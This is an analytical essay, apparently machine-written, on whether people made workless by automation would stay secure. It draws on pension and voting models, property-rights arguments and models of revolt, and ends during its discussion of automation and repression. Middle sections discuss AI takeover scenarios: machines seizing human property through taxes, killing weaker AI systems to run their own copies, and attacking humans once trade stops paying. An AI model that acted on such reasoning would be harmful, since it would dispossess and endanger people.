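# Would people who no longer produce anything stay secure? Welfare, family ties and reciprocal self-interest under decades of automation

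## The question and its terms

Every rich country supports large numbers of people who produce little or nothing that others pay for. They include children, most pensioners, many disabled people, and the idle rich, who live on the income from what they own. Such people are economically non-productive, a phrase that describes the market value of their labour, not their worth. A grandmother who looks after two toddlers all week does useful work, but she counts as non-productive because nobody pays her for it.

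In November 2026, 61.8% of Americans aged 16 and over had a job or were looking for one, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026). About 105 million were doing neither, and 5.5 million of them said they wanted a job. Many of the rest had retired, and some were students or parents at home, but hardly anyone proposes to take away their houses or savings.

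Would most people have that safety, and keep it for decades, if automation (machines and software doing the work people now do for pay) put them in the same position?

There are good reasons to think that people who no longer produce anything would stay secure. Trammell and Ho (2026) argue in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that essentially every developed country already makes large transfers to the destitute, the disabled and especially the elderly, and that nothing inherently prevents these transfers from continuing indefinitely. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which they take to include robots capable of physical work.) The economist Robin Hanson has compared people in an automated economy to today's retirees. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) are much more pessimistic in *Gradual Disempowerment*, where they fear that humans could gradually lose influence as economies,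 states and cultures stop needing them. States have relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service, and Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of public education and political rights to that reliance.

The comparison with pensioners is weakest on who pays. Those who pay for pensions today are mostly workers, who have ageing parents and expect to grow old themselves. In a heavily automated economy, the payers might be the owners of the machines, or a state that draws its revenue directly from the machines, and neither need expect to depend on a benefit one day. The main doubt is whether those who control the economy's output would keep sharing it, rather than whether there would be enough to share. Trammell and Ho allow that AGI might generate immense output, in which case a decent income for everyone could take a smaller share of the total than pensions take now.

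### Four mechanisms

Welfare arrangements are the pensions, benefits and public services that a state pays for out of its revenue. They depend on a tax base large enough to cover their cost, and on the recipients, or people who side with them, having enough political influence to keep governments paying.

Family ties lead relatives to give each other money and care, out of affection or duty. This support depends on someone in the family having an income to share, which for most families means a job. People with jobs and standing also protect their parents and children by making trouble for anyone who harms them.

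People act from reciprocal self-interest when they support dependants because they expect to be dependent later, or because they fear the precedent that abandoning dependants would set. This motive relies on their believing that they could plausibly become dependent themselves. A worker of forty has good reason to believe old age could make him dependent, but the owner of a thousand robots may have no reason to believe poverty could.

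Property law lets people live on rents, dividends and savings because their ownership rights don't depend on whether they work, but it doesn't help people who own nothing. It relies on judges and police who will enforce a title against a stronger party, and on other owners wanting the same rules for themselves.

In practice the mechanisms depend on one another. Trammell and Ho describe taxation as an equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing their behavior while everyone else's stays the same. If one rich citizen cheats on his taxes, the others' taxes fund a legal system that forces him to pay, and the others keep paying because they would face the same treatment. This can work even if the recipients aren't useful and the taxpayers aren't kind.

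Trammell and Ho add that the same logic could keep transfers going without a welfare policy. Robot owners who value each other's cooperation might happen to cooperate only with those who give a yearly sum to the rest of the population. But a shock, or a renegotiation among the wealthy, could end the arrangement, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it. Unlike voters in a welfare state, the people who live on the money would have no way to influence whether the payments continue.

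### Tolerated and robustly protected groups

A group's safety can rest on toleration or on robust protection, and the two look alike from outside. A tolerated group is safe only while it is useful, cheap to support or favoured by someone powerful. A robustly protected group keeps its treatment even without these advantages, because it can enforce its claims or because those who break them would suffer.

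Picture two elderly women on the same street. One draws a state pension. The law fixes the amount, she can appeal if the payments stop, and she votes, as do millions of others who draw the same pension. The other lives in a friend's spare room, without rent or lease, for as long as the friend likes having her there. On an ordinary Tuesday their lives are much the same, and a visitor who saw only that Tuesday could not tell which of them was secure. To find out, the visitor would have to wait for something to change:

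1. **Usefulness.** Does protection survive when the group stops being useful? The guest used to mind her friend's children, and the children have now left home.
2. **Cost.** Does it survive when support becomes costly? The friend loses her job and could let the room.
3. **Patron.** Does it survive when the group's patron falls? The friend dies, and her heirs want to sell.
4. **Opinion.** Does it survive when opinion turns? The friend's new husband thinks the guest is a sponger.

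The guest could fail any of these tests within a month. The pensioner is much safer, though not safe against everything. She passes the usefulness test because she was never useful to the office that pays her, and the fall of a minister or a party probably won't affect her pension either. Cost is a harder test, because a parliament that wants to save money can change the law that fixes her pension, though it would have to do so in public and face her at the next election. Opinion is the hardest of the four, because her vote would count for little against a settled majority.

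If a group has lived well for fifty years under favourable conditions, its comfort alone can't show whether it is robustly protected or has just been lucky. Evidence has to come from cases in which one of the four conditions really changed. Large-scale automation would test nearly everyone's security against the loss of usefulness at once. Whether cost, patronage and opinion would move in the same direction is a separate question. A group could remain comfortable after losing its usefulness and then lose its protection twenty years later for one of the other reasons.

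### Two slow pressures

Competitive pressure is the advantage that firms, states or groups gain over rivals by spending less on people who produce nothing. Suppose two neighbouring countries compete for automated factories. One taxes the factories at 40% and pays every resident an income, while the other taxes them at 15% and pays nothing. If the owners can move, the first country loses its tax base or cuts its payments, even if its voters and ministers all want the payments to continue. Kulveit and colleagues describe a version of this among firms. Employers of people must pay minimum wages and social security contributions and follow safety rules. AI systems carry few comparable costs, so a company that holds back from using them falls behind companies that use them.

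Cultural pressure is a change in shared values and norms that makes supporting a group seem less obligatory, or even wrong. Imagine a country where two generations have lived on a state income. At first everyone describes the income as something citizens are owed. Later the few who still earn start calling it an indulgence, their children grow up hearing it called that, and eventually a government makes a cut that would once have driven it from office. The country could still afford the payments, and no rival forced the cut.

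Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to take the cultural route seriously. They treat norms and beliefs as variants that spread among people and depend on their human hosts. Norms that badly damaged a community tended to disappear, because the community lost out to others. On this account, a society that let its ordinary people sicken used to lose workers and soldiers, which limited how far neglect could go. That limit is weaker where machines do the work and the fighting. The argument is theoretical. Many societies have looked after people who were no longer useful, and the argument leaves open how much of people's concern for the weak ever depended on such a limit.

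### Why decades matter

Both pressures could be slight in any given year and still decide the outcome. Suppose a group has the same chance, p, of losing its protection each year. The chance that it loses protection at least once in n years is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Over 30 years, that is 26% if p is 1% and 60% if p is 3%. Someone who loses her last job at 30 may need support for another 50 years, over which even the 1% yearly risk grows to 39%. Keeping the 30-year risk below 5% would require a yearly chance under about 0.17%, or roughly one in 600.

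Nobody has measured p for a population without work, and a constant p is surely too simple. A breach may become less likely with each year of kept promises, as habits and institutions form around the payments. It may also become more likely, if people gradually lose the votes, savings or organisations with which they could have resisted. The formula also treats a cut that a later government reverses the same as a permanent one. That difference matters a great deal here, because people whose labour nobody wants cannot win back what they lost by striking.

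### Where automation stands

The widespread loss of economic value that the question presupposes has not happened so far. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, but unemployment dipped to 4%, its lowest since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Retirements and the immigration crackdown mean that the country needs fewer new jobs, and the boom in AI investment has raised blue-collar hiring. In the Census Bureau's survey of 19 October to 1 November, 24.2% of US employers said they used AI in some business function, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. The share was 24.6% in the previous survey, but the two figures may not be comparable because the bureau had just replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question, on a presidential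 order, and "do not know" answers jumped from 9.6% to 13.9%. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the average share using AI was about 41%, as Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Few employers have cut jobs because of AI. Only 2% had done so in a February Census survey cited by Tran (2026) in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, and nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment at their own firm over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three.

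The clearest sign of strain is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used American payroll records in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* to compare workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations more and less exposed to AI. By June 2026, their employment in the highly exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, up from a 15% gap a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no such gap. Firms were mostly hiring fewer young people, with little sign of extra dismissals. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, updated in October, showed the decline still deepening.

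Researchers dispute how much of this AI has caused. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the diagnosis flawed when the estimate was 16%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves warn that the gap shrinks once they account for education, and that some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use. But if the pattern spreads, it would produce non-productive people who, unlike pensioners, never got a first job and so have no past work to point to when asking for support.

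### What kinds of evidence exist

No society has yet run without the labour of most of its people. Kulveit and colleagues say that the protection people get from being needed is hard to recognise "because we have never seen its absence". All the evidence therefore comes from other situations, and each kind has its own gap.

Economists and game theorists have built formal models of support between generations and of bargaining between owners and everyone else. These models can show what conditions would make support last, but other evidence is needed to show whether those conditions hold. Experiments and surveys reveal who people think deserves help, but the participants grew up where most adults work, and their answers seldom require them to give up much. Studies of families under economic strain track the money and care actually provided, usually in places where some relative or the state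 still had an income.

Historical cases bear more directly on the question, because they include groups that lost everything. But those groups were mostly minorities, in societies that still needed other people's labour even when they no longer wanted theirs. The record of welfare states since the 1970s is a far better sample, covering hundreds of millions of people over half a century, but the voters who decided on the cuts were largely workers who expected to draw a pension one day. States that live on oil and pay their citizens from it are the closest match, because the government's money doesn't depend on most citizens working. But in several of them migrants do much of the work, so their citizens are more like a comfortable class living off other people's labour than a whole population living off machines.

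## Models of support between generations and of respect for property

Economists have asked for decades why selfish workers would keep paying for pensioners, who can do nothing for them in return. Their answer depends on workers expecting to grow old. Writers on property offer a separate argument, meant to hold even when the strong expect never to need support.

### The pension game

The standard tool is the overlapping-generations game, a model in which each generation works, then grows old, and decides while working whether to support the generation before it. The setting goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson's 1958 "consumption-loan" economy. In its simplest form, people live for two periods, earn a harvest when young and nothing when old, and can't store grain. A young worker would like to lend part of his harvest and be repaid in old age, but he has nobody to lend to. The people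 who are old now will be dead by then, and the workers who could feed him haven't been born yet. Each generation therefore eats its whole harvest when young and starves when old.

Every generation would do better if each young generation gave part of its harvest to the old. The market outcome is therefore not "Pareto-optimal", and a government can improve on it, as HET Website's *Overlapping Generations* explains.

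Hammond (1975), in *Charity*, asked whether egoists might cooperate in this way for their own reasons. Rangel (2003), in *Forward and Backward Intergenerational Goods*, summarises Hammond's "Pension Game", in which the young have an income, the old have none, and nobody can save. The game still has equilibria in which every young generation supports the old, which makes everyone better off.

Michihiro Kandori studied a different arrangement in 1992, in which everyone alive acts at the same time, as colleagues in a firm do. *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games* (2023) credits him with extending the "folk theorem" to groups whose members join and leave at different dates. The theorem is a standard result that patient people who deal with each other repeatedly can sustain almost any outcome that leaves each of them better off than acting alone. Cooperation of this kind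 needs members who are patient or live a long time, because someone in his last period has no future benefits to lose and will shirk. This problem doesn't arise in the pension game, where the old only receive and so don't need to be motivated.

### What punishes a generation that stops paying

In Rangel's model, the rule is that workers support their elders unless those elders failed, without good reason, to support their own. If the workers of 2050 refuse to pay without good reason, the workers of 2080 owe them nothing and keep the money. The workers of 2110 still pay the 2080 generation in full, because that generation followed the rule. The penalty lasts for one generation and falls only on the defaulters.

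The punishment works even if nobody is angry, because the workers of 2080 save money by refusing to pay the defaulters. If they took pity and paid anyway, they would break the rule and forfeit their own pensions.

A selfish generation will follow the rule if

V(w − b) + B(b′) ≥ V(w) + B(0).

Here w is the generation's lifetime wealth, b is what it pays its elders and b′ is what it later receives. V measures how much people value their private spending, and B measures how much they value their support in old age. The left side is the value of paying and then drawing a pension, and the right side is the value of keeping everything and getting nothing later. Rangel proved that if any system of penalties can sustain a given pattern of support, the one-generation penalty can sustain it too.

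The same selfish people can also settle into an equilibrium with no support. If workers expect their successors to pay nothing whatever they do, they have no reason to pay either. Rangel says that the model allows many outcomes, including wastefully large pensions, and that game theory has no satisfactory way to choose among them. So the model explains how support could last among selfish people but doesn't guarantee that it will.

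Children are in a weaker position than the old. Adults get nothing back from schools that later generations build, so selfish adults would spend nothing on schools if that were their only decision. Rangel's solution is to link the two kinds of spending, so that people draw a pension only if they both supported their elders and invested enough in the young. How much spending this can support depends on the value of the pension, not on how much good the schools do. Rangel also allows for parents' love of their children. If parents cared about their descendants' happiness exactly as they care about their own, the problem would disappear. If they only want their children to have certain things, such as an education, the link is still needed to reach the best level of spending.

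Rangel wrote this part of the model with the environment and education in mind, but it also matters for automation. Children who will never earn a wage cannot pay anyone's pension from their wages. Their elders would therefore have no selfish reason to invest in them, and any investment would have to come from affection.

In Rangel's model, a law that guarantees a minimum pension rules out the outcome in which the old get nothing. But it also weakens the penalty for defaulting, since a defaulter still collects the minimum, and so reduces how much people will voluntarily give beyond that amount. The model also assumes the law stays in force, whereas over several decades the danger is that someone repeals it.

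### When people cannot see the past

Under Rangel's rule, workers need to know what several earlier generations did. A worker who learns that her parents refused to support her grandparents can't tell whether this was a betrayal or a fair punishment unless she knows what her grandparents did. To judge that, she needs to know what her great-grandparents did.

Bhaskar (1998), in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, showed that even mild limits on what people know about the past can destroy support. The logic is easiest to follow if each generation sees only what the last two did:

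1. A worker cares about how her successors will treat her. They will see what she did and what her parents did, but not what her grandparents did. Her grandparents' conduct can't affect her reward, so she ignores it.
2. Her successors reason in the same way, so they look only at what she did and ignore what her parents did. Her parents' conduct now can't affect her reward either, and she ignores that too.
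3. If every generation ignores how its parents behaved, refusing to pay carries no penalty. Nobody pays.

If workers remembered ten generations, support would still unravel, but it would take longer. Support can survive if workers are exactly indifferent between paying and refusing, and choose at random with the right probabilities. But Bhaskar found that small random differences in people's preferences break this balance, leaving no support as the only outcome. Yoon (2001), in *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability*, reached a similar conclusion for certain classes of games in which newcomers see only recent history.

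States keep records of who contributed to pensions, and a law can specify whom officials must pay even if no one remembers why, so the result doesn't imply that pensions are about to unravel. It is more worrying for informal understandings, including any expectation that future owners will honour what their predecessors owed to people who once worked. Those owners couldn't tell from a payment record whether an earlier cut was fair retaliation or opportunism.

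Not every economist thinks pensions depend on such penalties. Gonzales Eiras and Niepelt (2007) deliberately left them out of a voting model, while granting that reputation may be part of why pension programmes exist. Old people vote, so candidates have a reason to offer them benefits. Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin (1999), in *Gerontocracy, Retirement, and Social Security*, argued that political pressure takes time, which gives the old an advantage over people with jobs. By that reasoning, a population without work would be a powerful lobby, provided that governments still responded to people's votes and to the time they spent on political pressure.

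### How the bargain can stop paying

The threat of losing a pension deters only people for whom the pension is a good deal. Boldrin and Rustichini (2000), in *Political Equilibria with Social Security*, modelled a system that voters can end at any time. At each vote, people decide whether to pay the elderly what the previous generation promised and what to promise themselves. Voters can support pensions because workers gain from the trade between generations. They can also support them because a pension tax leads workers to save less, which makes capital scarcer and raises the return on their savings. If that return rises enough, the median voter, whose vote decides the majority, gains despite the tax.

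In Boldrin and Rustichini's earlier version, *Equilibria with Social Security* (1995), voters introduce pensions when population grows fast enough relative to the productivity of capital. Under these pensions, today's workers pay today's pensioners directly, so what a generation gets back depends on how much the total wage bill has grown by the time it retires, whereas what it would have earned by investing depends on the return to capital.

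Automation could shift both sides of that comparison against the pension system. Suppose total wages shrink by 3% a year for 30 years while savings earn 3%. With an unchanged tax rate, a worker who pays 20 into the pension system gets back about 8. He would have had about 49 if he had invested the money. A selfish voter who understood this would default, even though nobody had broken a promise to him. A government could tax capital instead of wages, but then the money would come from owners, whose interest in the system is quite different from a worker's.

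Support between generations would also break down if workers knew which generation would be the last with wages worth taxing. That generation would expect nothing back, so it would refuse to pay. The generation before it could work this out and would refuse too, and so on back to the present. In reality nobody will know the date, and this uncertainty should preserve some of the motive to pay for a while.

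### How likely must dependence be?

An example with invented numbers shows roughly how much the motive depends on expecting to need help. A worker earns 100 and gives up 20 to support dependants. If he becomes a dependant in old age, he will have 10 of his own, and the next generation will add 20. His satisfaction rises with the logarithm of what he consumes, so each extra unit adds less than the last. He gives old age 0.6 of the weight he gives the present (a discount factor of 0.6).

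Let p be the chance that he becomes a dependant. Paying costs him ln(100/80), or about 0.22, now. It gains him 0.6 × ln(30/10), or about 0.66, but only if he needs the support. Paying is therefore worthwhile only if

p > ln(100/80) / (0.6 × ln(30/10)) ≈ 0.34.

Someone who fully expects to grow old and poor clears this threshold easily. He would pay even if he thought the next generation was only 50% likely to do its part. Someone who puts p at 0.2 would give 2, but not 5 or 20. Below about 0.17, no payment is worth making, however small.

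The owner of a thousand robots, unlike the worker, might have a p of only 0.01. If supporting people without work took 20% of his income, he would refuse, because the threshold would be 0.34, the same as for the worker. But the threshold falls quickly as the share falls. If automation made the economy so rich that the levy took only 0.5% of his income, the threshold would be about 0.008, and he would pay the levy as a kind of cheap insurance against ruin. Trammell and Ho's point about immense output is strongest in this case. Still, people who are supported because it costs little are only tolerated, and the owner could change his mind if the levy rose to 2%.

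A machine that will never age, fall ill or go out of use has a p of zero, so reciprocal self-interest gives it no reason to pay anything, however rich it is. It would need some other reason to leave people alone.

### The precedent argument

Pensions and respect for property can support each other. Rangel describes a 1988 model by Laurence Kotlikoff and colleagues in which each generation would like to promise low taxes on capital but can't bind itself to keep the promise once it would gain by breaking it. The solution is a compact in which each generation gives a large sum to the one before, provided that generation kept to the compact and taxed capital lightly in its own time. The prospect of losing this money in old age deters each generation from taxing capital heavily.

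Hanson dropped the pension and kept the fear of consequences. The precedent argument is the claim that nobody will dispossess a weak group because each member of the strong coalition fears being next. In *Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he observed that everyone else could gang up on retirees, or on the sick or the idle rich, and take what they have. He gave several reasons why this doesn't happen:

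- Organising the seizure is expensive, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile.
- Having organised one seizure, people would find the next one easier. Each member of the coalition would therefore have more reason to fear becoming a victim later.
- A group with friends, relatives and business partners throughout society would hear of the plan early. Its members could retaliate, propose a different victim or resist, and many outsiders would suffer from their loss.

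Hanson was answering people who feared that robots would exterminate humanity. He saw no more reason for robots to kill people than for people now to kill retirees, as long as robots gained power gradually and lived under the same law as everyone else. He has also compared living in the later era, when machines are vastly more capable, to choosing a country to retire to. A retiree has few skills to sell and mostly needs neighbours who respect property. He thought that in such a rich world, even a modest income from property would buy people a comfortable place.

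In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi applied the argument to a world in which human labour is completely obsolete. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, and he wants the law to let sufficiently capable AI systems earn wages and own things. His main example is Alaska, which holds about $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could strip Alaskans of their rights by constitutional amendment and would easily win a war. Affection for Alaskans is part of why they don't, but Assadi thinks the main reason is that people everywhere would wonder whose property was next and would stop working and investing.

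He supports this with the example of Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks took over most land and factories. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he said that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also coming out of a world war and fighting a civil war, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the damage the seizures caused. Taking the savings of people who run nothing might also disrupt production much less than taking farms and factories from the people running them, as the Bolsheviks did.

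### A formula for the fear of being next

The argument becomes clearer with a little algebra. Suppose a group owns a share s of all wealth. A coalition of everyone else takes it and splits it in proportion to what each member already owns. Each member's wealth grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s). But the seizure creates a chance q that the member will lose everything in a later round. On average, his wealth changes by a factor of

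(1 − q) / (1 − s),

which is greater than 1 only if q is less than s.

A small group is therefore a poor target. If it owns 1% of all wealth, a 2% chance of being next is enough to deter the coalition. The cost of organising, which Hanson points out, makes small groups safer still, because a coalition that must spend 2% of its wealth to seize that 1% would lose money even if it had no chance of being next.

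A rich group is in much more danger. People today own nearly everything, so early in an automated economy s could be close to 1, and fear of setting a precedent would do little to deter machines strong enough to take it all. If the machines then accumulated wealth much faster than people did, s would fall and people would become less tempting to rob. On this reasoning, the most dangerous period is when people have lost their power but still own most of the wealth.

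The formula values a gamble at its average outcome, but most people are more cautious than that. Suppose a coalition is considering taking the wealth of a group that holds 10% of the total, and a member who later becomes a victim would lose 90% of what he has. If he cares only about the average, he goes ahead when q is below about 11%. If he values wealth by its logarithm, as the worker did, he goes ahead only when q is below about 4.6%.

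All of this depends on q, which nobody can measure in advance. Its value depends on why the rest of the coalition thinks the seizure happened. If they conclude that the strong may rob the weak, every member who might one day be weak has reason to worry. But a machine has nothing to fear if the lesson is that humans may not own things. In that case q is near zero, and even a very small group is worth robbing once organising the seizure is easy enough.

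### Can the rule be confined to people?

Assadi accepts that this is the weak point. In his account, secure property is a focal point, an arrangement people settle on because each expects the others to. It protects people only as long as machines would lose more than they gained by switching to another arrangement. He considers three alternatives: one supremely powerful system owns everything, only systems with superhuman ability to coordinate own property, or only AI systems own property.

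He concedes that his argument fails if a single system overtakes everyone else, since it would have no peers to frighten. He estimates a 5 to 10% chance of a sudden "software intelligence explosion", which might produce such a system, but he calls the evidence for this estimate extremely noisy.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pressed Assadi on the case of many systems. Filan suggested that machines could distinguish between those who produce something and those who produce nothing, and that a machine with a job would have no reason to worry about ending up in the second group. Assadi replied that a machine that is useful today will later become obsolete. When better systems take its job, it will still own what it saved and will be in the same position as the humans, so it has reason to oppose any rule that lets the productive rob the unproductive.

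Obsolescence would give machines the kind of p that old age gives workers, but it is less clear whether p would be high enough. Filan suggested that owners might keep upgrading machines, or that progress might eventually run out, and in either case the best systems would never become obsolete. Assadi answered that those systems might still depend on weaker ones, which could refuse to work or demand higher wages if they saw humans robbed. Filan replied that the strong systems could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers. They would gain more from this than Americans would from conquering Alaska, because Americans could not fill Alaska with copies of themselves. Assadi thought the weaker systems could threaten to destroy their own hardware first. Neither had much evidence about which side would win, and they agreed that the question was open.

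Online critics of the property argument have challenged its comparison with pensioners. One gave three reasons why young people don't kill the retired and divide up their savings: the young want to retire someday, they care about their parents, and they would struggle to coordinate against the power the old have accumulated. Only the difficulty of coordinating might also restrain AI systems, and the critic doubted that it would restrain systems much smarter than people for long. The systems wouldn't need violence either, because they could vote for taxes on land and other resources that people couldn't afford to pay.

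A defender replied that any group of machines that seized property this way could later fall victim to the same thing, and that a group able to profit from a seizure won't necessarily carry one out, just as human societies leave the Amish alone. In this view, we can expect property to be secure where nobody knows who will be powerful next, as long as the parties either dislike risk or gain from investment and trade. The critic asked how much the machines would have to dislike risk, and how large the gains would have to be, before anyone should stake human survival on this argument. The question is reasonable, and the formula above shows how much the outcome depends on the numbers.

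Another critic compared people with wild animals, whose land humans take because animals can't resist and their labour is worth little. When a defender pointed out that pensioners and the idle rich produce nothing either, critics repeated that people expect to grow old themselves and that relatives would protest. They added that the law has shut whole classes of people out of property before, including slaves and married women. So a legal order can last a long time while denying property rights to some people, and those who have these rights don't always feel threatened.

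Assadi argues that intelligence doesn't remove the obstacles to coordination, because even perfectly rational parties hide information from each other and can't always bind themselves to keep a deal. Machines might show each other their code, but neural networks are opaque even to themselves. They might jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce an agreement, but one of the builders could hide a back door in it. He also argues that a gap in ability doesn't have to end in robbery. His example is a man selling ice cream on a beach, who is safe even though Amazon is vastly better than he is at organising people and contracts.

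He also doubts that a conflict would set machines against humans. Most differences between groups in a society never become the dividing line in a conflict, and if AI systems join the economy gradually, he expects coalitions that include both people and machines. He warns that denying AI systems any rights would make them more likely to unite against humans, as slaves who revolted did against free people in general.

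The reply about mixed coalitions is persuasive for the early decades, when people would still own companies, run governments and work alongside machines, but much weaker for later ones. A human ally who contributes no labour, votes or force is in the coalition out of habit. The ice cream seller is safe partly because the same police and courts protect him and Amazon's shareholders. Assadi himself cites the removal of the Cherokee as a case of a state breaking its treaties with a weaker people, though he thinks it was a costly mistake.

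Taxation is a harder problem for the precedent argument, because it can take the same property gradually. Confiscating everything people own would alarm every other owner, but a tax on idle land that rises by half a point a year probably wouldn't, since governments already tax land and owners keep investing. If machines put their own land to better use and could easily pay the tax, they could use it to force people to give up their land without setting a precedent that threatened any machine's property.

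### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AI systems to have property and contract rights, but for a different reason. They argue that these systems would leave people alone because trading with people is profitable.

They start with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace than at war. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 1,000 if both attack and 3,000 if neither does. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. A treaty wouldn't help, because no court could enforce it against the winner of a war.

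Small, repeated contracts can be worth more to each side than an attack. Suppose an AI system sells a vaccine for computing time, and each side gains 3 from the deal. Courts can enforce a bargain of that size, and the two sides can repeat it, whereas an attack happens only once. After 1,667 rounds, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking at the start.

The model ignores impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more rounds were needed, but more rounds are enough only if the two sides value each round almost as much as the one before. If each round is worth a fraction d of the previous one, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. Two sides could easily be that patient if they traded thousands of times a day, but not if they traded once a year.

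The model also depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think people could have something to sell for longer than most expect because of comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by hiring someone less skilled if your own time is worth more elsewhere. They imagine a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in 30 minutes. Doing them would mean losing $500 of work, so she pays an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. Machines that were better than people at everything might hire people for the same reason.

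Whether people would stay secure depends on what machines are short of. If computer chips are scarce, a machine might pay people to maintain its servers and save its chips for better uses, since people don't need chips to live. If energy is scarce, people compete for it by eating and heating their homes, and the machine would do better to take the energy and "let humans starve in the dark". Salib and Goldstein accept that if human labour loses all value, their argument fails and machines would do best by seizing what people own. Trade in land and other resources could postpone this, but only until the machines had bought what they wanted.

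By their numbers, peace could end before people stop working. Once both sides can see that fewer than 1,667 profitable rounds remain, an attack is worth more than all the remaining trade, so each side has reason to strike first. Their model requires that neither side knows when the trading will stop.

This makes gains from trade a poor guide to the safety of people who no longer produce anything, since they have no work to sell. Assadi's argument applies to them only if they own something. A retired engineer with shares in a robot company would have a claim that other owners might defend out of self-interest. Her neighbour, who rents his flat and lost his job at 30, owns nothing that a rule against theft could protect. He needs someone to give him an income and would have to bargain for it.

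## Models of bargaining between owners and people without work

People who own nothing and can't sell their labour have little to offer in a bargain, but they may still be able to make threats. Some economists trace much of the welfare state to such threats. On their account, workers won the vote and the benefits that followed because they could stop production, refuse to fight or overthrow the government, and the rich preferred sharing to taking that risk. If they are right, people without work are secure only to the extent that they can still make such threats.

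### Why elites gave up power as well as money

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) try to explain why frightened nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who would then tax them, when they could have kept power and handed out money instead. Their explanation is the commitment problem: a powerful party cannot bind itself to keep a promise once keeping it is no longer in its interest. When it honoured both men's work, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) cited the same problem as a reason why harmful institutions so often persist.

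The argument has four steps:

1. A rich elite governs a poor majority, which could seize power by revolt. Revolt is costly, so it is worth trying only at certain moments, such as a deep recession or a lost war.
2. These moments pass. While one lasts, the elite offers money to keep the peace.
3. The poor know that the elite will stop paying once the danger is over. If such moments are rare, even a generous payment now may not be enough to buy them off.
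4. The elite therefore extends the vote. The poor can then tax the rich in quiet years too, when they couldn't have revolted.

A simplified version of the "revolution constraint" shows why timing matters so much. Suppose a poor man earns w a year. The elite pays him an extra T in years when revolt is possible and nothing in other years. A revolt would give him R a year for good. Let q be the chance that revolt is possible in any given year, and let δ be the weight he gives next year relative to this one. Money alone prevents revolt only if

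w + T × [1 − δ(1 − q)] ≥ R.

With w = 10, T = 10, R = 16 and δ = 0.95, the left side is 20 if revolt is possible every year, so he stays at home. If revolt is possible only one year in ten, the left side is 11.45, and he revolts while he can. Payments alone keep him at home only if revolt is possible in at least 58% of years. With the vote, he can secure the extra 10 every year, which brings the left side back to 20.

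So the vote matters most to a group that rarely gets a chance to revolt, and a group that could always revolt wouldn't need it. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) corrected the exact conditions for this result, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) revisited the corrected proposition by treating democratization as a matter of degree.

If automation took the man's job, w would fall and he would have more reason to revolt. But if machines guard the government, q could fall to zero and stay there, and an elite that had never extended the vote would then pay nothing. People in today's democracies already have the vote, so their security depends on whether they keep it once nobody fears them. The simple model can't settle that because it assumes that the vote, once given, is never taken away.

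### Did fear of revolution extend the vote?

In *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), Aidt and Jensen tested the theory that governments extend the vote when they fear revolution, using evidence from Europe between 1820 and 1938. Nobody can observe a government's fear directly, so they used revolutionary events in neighbouring countries as a stand-in, since these should alarm a government whatever is happening in its own politics. They found that extensions of the vote tended to follow such events.

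This is good evidence that revolutions abroad mattered, but weaker evidence about why, because a foreign revolution also spreads ideas, and some rulers may have found them persuasive. More importantly for people without work, the study covers how Europeans gained the vote when factories and armies needed them, so it can't show whether they would have kept it once they were no longer needed.

### Automation and repression

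*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) presents a more pessimistic model than Acemoglu's earlier work on the subject. In it, society consists of owners of capital and workers who own none. Machines and people can both do every task, and owners choose how many tasks to automate. Workers then decide whether to revolt.

A worker who stays at home keeps her wage, w. If she joins the revolt, she gives up the wage, bears a cost c and gains b if the revolt succeeds. It succeeds if enough others join, but nobody knows how many are enough. Each worker has only a private and slightly inaccurate estimate of the regime's strength. Economists call this a global game, and they use it because it removes an awkward ambiguity. If everyone knew the regime's strength exactly, universal revolt and universal quiet could both be equilibria, and the theory couldn't choose between them.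 With private estimates there is only one equilibrium. The worker whose estimate leaves her exactly undecided thinks every turnout equally likely, from nobody to everybody, and working back from her choice gives the probability that the regime survives:

(w + c) / b.

The reward b rises with profits per worker. Without the cost c, the regime's chance of survival is therefore labour's total income divided by capital's, then divided by β, which measures how attractive a successful revolt is. If β is 4 and labour gets 60% of national income, the regime survives with a probability of 37.5%. If labour's share falls to 20%, the probability is about 6%. No real country is so fragile, but the model's results depend on survival becoming less likely as labour's share falls.

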